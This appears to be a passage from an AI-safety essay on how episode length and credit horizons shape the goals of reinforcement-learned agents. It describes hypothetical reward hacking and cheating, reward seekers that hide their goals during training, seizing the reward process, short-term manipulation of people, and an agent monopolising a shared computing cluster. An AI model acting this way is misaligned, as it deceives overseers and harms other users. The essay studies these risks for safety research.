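
A short credit horizon strengthens the third step. Even within a week, a scheme that starts on day 1 and brings a benefit on day 6 might raise the pass rate by only one percentage point. Detecting that increase takes about 40,000 attempts, according to the earlier rule of 4/d².

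Cheating that works, however, has a large effect on how often an agent passes. Suppose an agent passes a quarter of its honest attempts and all of the attempts where it cheats. If it cheats half the time, the 75-point difference shows up within about seven attempts, no matter how early in the episode the cheating begins. An agent can therefore learn a long-range cheat even when training is too noisy for it to learn careful long-range planning.

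The fourth step concerns the agent's goals, and here a short credit horizon can weaken the argument, because the noise that stops training from teaching subtle long-range behaviour also stops it from removing such behaviour. Suppose pretraining has left a model with a goal that reaches years ahead, and pursuing this goal lowers its pass rate by one percentage point. On average, training pushes against the goal. But the Qwen 3.8 run had about 25,000 attempts in all, too few to detect a one-point effect reliably even if every task had presented the same choice. If the goal doesn't lower the pass rate at all, training doesn't push against it.

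### Do longer episodes encourage longer-range goals?

Carlsmith argues that training on month-long episodes creates no direct pressure towards goals beyond the month. Training can't punish a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because that is outside any incentivized episode. It does punish a model that gives up reward within the month to benefit those galaxies, unless the model realises this and pursues reward during training. The same argument applies whether episodes last five minutes or a year.

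Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If it acquires a long-term goal for some other reason, it already has many of the reasoning habits it needs to pursue that goal. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but calls this intuition "very hazy" and can't justify it.

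Long episodes build habits of looking ahead only if they produce a long effective planning horizon. When Dang and colleagues trained a terminal agent on longer recordings, it improved mainly at recovering from errors, which it could do one turn at a time. If month-long reinforcement learning had the same effect, the agent would get little practice at reasoning about distant consequences. That would weaken Carlsmith's concern, but the training would also do less for the long-range planning that developers want.

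### How much harm fits into a week?

An agent with only short-term aims can still be dangerous if a harmful plan can pay off before the episode ends. Carlsmith points out that a model trained on month-long episodes that pursues only its reward would have an incentive to join an effort to seize control of the reward process, if the effort could succeed within the month. As episodes get longer, more such plans pay off in time, and a model that pursues only its reward behaves more like one with hidden long-term aims.

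Shah's limit of a week or a month allows an agent to do a great deal of work, even if it rules out plans that must wait years for other people to act. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 30 million tokens in a week, fifteen times the research agent's total for two weeks, and developers can run many copies at once. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to produce their computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

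People discussed this problem before developers trained language models on long tasks. *The Scale Problem in AI*, a 2022 blog post, imagines an AI trained only on 15-minute episodes. The AI would have "15 minutes of charisma", meaning it could manipulate people for a short time but couldn't predict how they would later turn against it. The post guesses that an AI with superhuman abilities over such short periods could still do a lot of damage.

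One reader commented that an agent with short-term goals may still need to understand long-term ones. For example, whether someone will accept a bribe in the next seven minutes may depend on their plans to leave a job in three months. The agent would learn about such plans because doing so helps it now, even though it has no plans of its own beyond the episode.

Another reader expected agents trained on short episodes to be bad at long plans, because short episodes seldom include recessions, market shifts or other rare events, so an agent gets little practice at making plans that survive them. The reply was that a model can read about such events, and may know more about past stock market crashes than any living trader. Knowing about crashes doesn't guarantee that an agent will prepare for one, but the reply is persuasive for a language model, because so much of its knowledge comes from text.

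### Reward in this episode or in every episode

Shah's third step predicts an agent that wants a high score in its current episode. An agent that cares about reward for its own sake could also want high scores in other episodes, such as those of every copy of the model with the same parameters. Researchers call the first agent an on-episode reward seeker and the second a beyond-episode reward seeker.

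Beyond-episode reward seekers are probably much more dangerous than on-episode ones. An on-episode reward seeker gains nothing from being deployed later, so it has little reason to hide its motives for long, and separate copies have no common interest. Beyond-episode reward seekers would share a goal across copies and over time, and could accept less reward now in return for more later.

Which kind training produces may depend less on how long episodes are than on whether they affect each other. People usually write about an AI model as a single thing with one name, so a model may start reinforcement learning already treating all its copies as itself. If each episode is isolated, caring about the other copies doesn't lower the model's reward, so training creates no pressure against it.

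When episodes interact, training can discourage a model from caring about other copies of itself. Suppose several copies work on the same program, and developers score each one only on its own part. A copy that spends time helping the others gets a lower score.

This pressure can have two results. The agent may come to care only about its own episode, which might take just a small change to its parameters because the two motives are so similar. Or it may learn to act as training demands while keeping its wider goal, which requires it to understand how training works and to plan around it. One estimate from 2026 divides the probability for near-future reward seekers as follows:

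| Type of reward seeker | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Cares only about the current episode | 55% |
| Cares about other episodes and protects this goal during training | 25% |
| Cares about other episodes but doesn't protect this goal | 20% |

These estimates are one person's tentative judgement. They apply only to models that already seek reward for its own sake, so the 45% for the two beyond-episode types isn't the probability that a model will have dangerous long-term goals. Still, if they are about right, the agent Shah expects is the most likely kind of reward seeker by only a small margin.

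### Long episodes scored on results, or short ones scored by a judge?

Suppose developers want an agent that is good at two-week research projects. They could run whole projects and reward the final result, or run short stretches of work and have a judge score each step by how much it should help the project.

Training on whole projects teaches the research agent to do whatever raises its final score on day 14. This includes occupying the shared computing cluster in the earlier example, if the extra computing power helps the agent pass and the final check doesn't measure the harm to other users.

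There is now good evidence that models can learn from a single score after hours of work. Besides the gain for Qwen 3.8, Yang and colleagues raised their model's success on a terminal benchmark from 49.4% to 64.0%. Their first attempt, with a pass-or-fail reward, never did better than the starting model. They succeeded after they started scoring each episode by the number of separate checks it passed. They call this a process reward, although the agent still receives it only at the end. The finer score may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers probably changed the training tasks too. A count of passed checks can also reward an agent for collecting easy points, so they removed tasks whose checks were too weak to confirm that the job was done.

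Judging single steps, as MONA does, can remove the incentive for such plans. But if developers add the judge's scores to a reward for the final result, the research agent still gains from occupying the cluster unless the judge deducts more than the agent gains. The evidence for judging steps also comes from tasks much smaller than a research project.

It is also less clear what goals an agent learns from a judge. It might learn to please the judge at every step, a very short-range aim, or to want the distant result itself, such as the long-term profit in Carlsmith's earlier example.

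For this reason, Carlsmith thinks that short episodes judged for their long-term results carry their own risk. The judge's forecasts can extend over years, so the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the agent thinks during training. These forecasts are also imprecise. A judge may be able to predict that a decision will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people. A reward based on what actually happened over those years could distinguish success that harmed people from success that didn't. With only a forecast, developers find it harder to control which long-term goal the agent learns.

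Short episodes are safest when the judge scores each step only on whether it is sound and permitted, not on its distant results. Agents trained this way learn less of the long-range planning that developers wanted to teach.

Developers could compare the two designs by training two copies of one model on the same projects. After a project receives its final score, they would give each copy a harmless way to improve the project's results a month later without hurting its next task. A copy with no goal beyond its score would ignore this opportunity. If the copy trained by a judge took it more often than the other copy, this would support Carlsmith's concern that short episodes can produce longer-range goals than long ones do.
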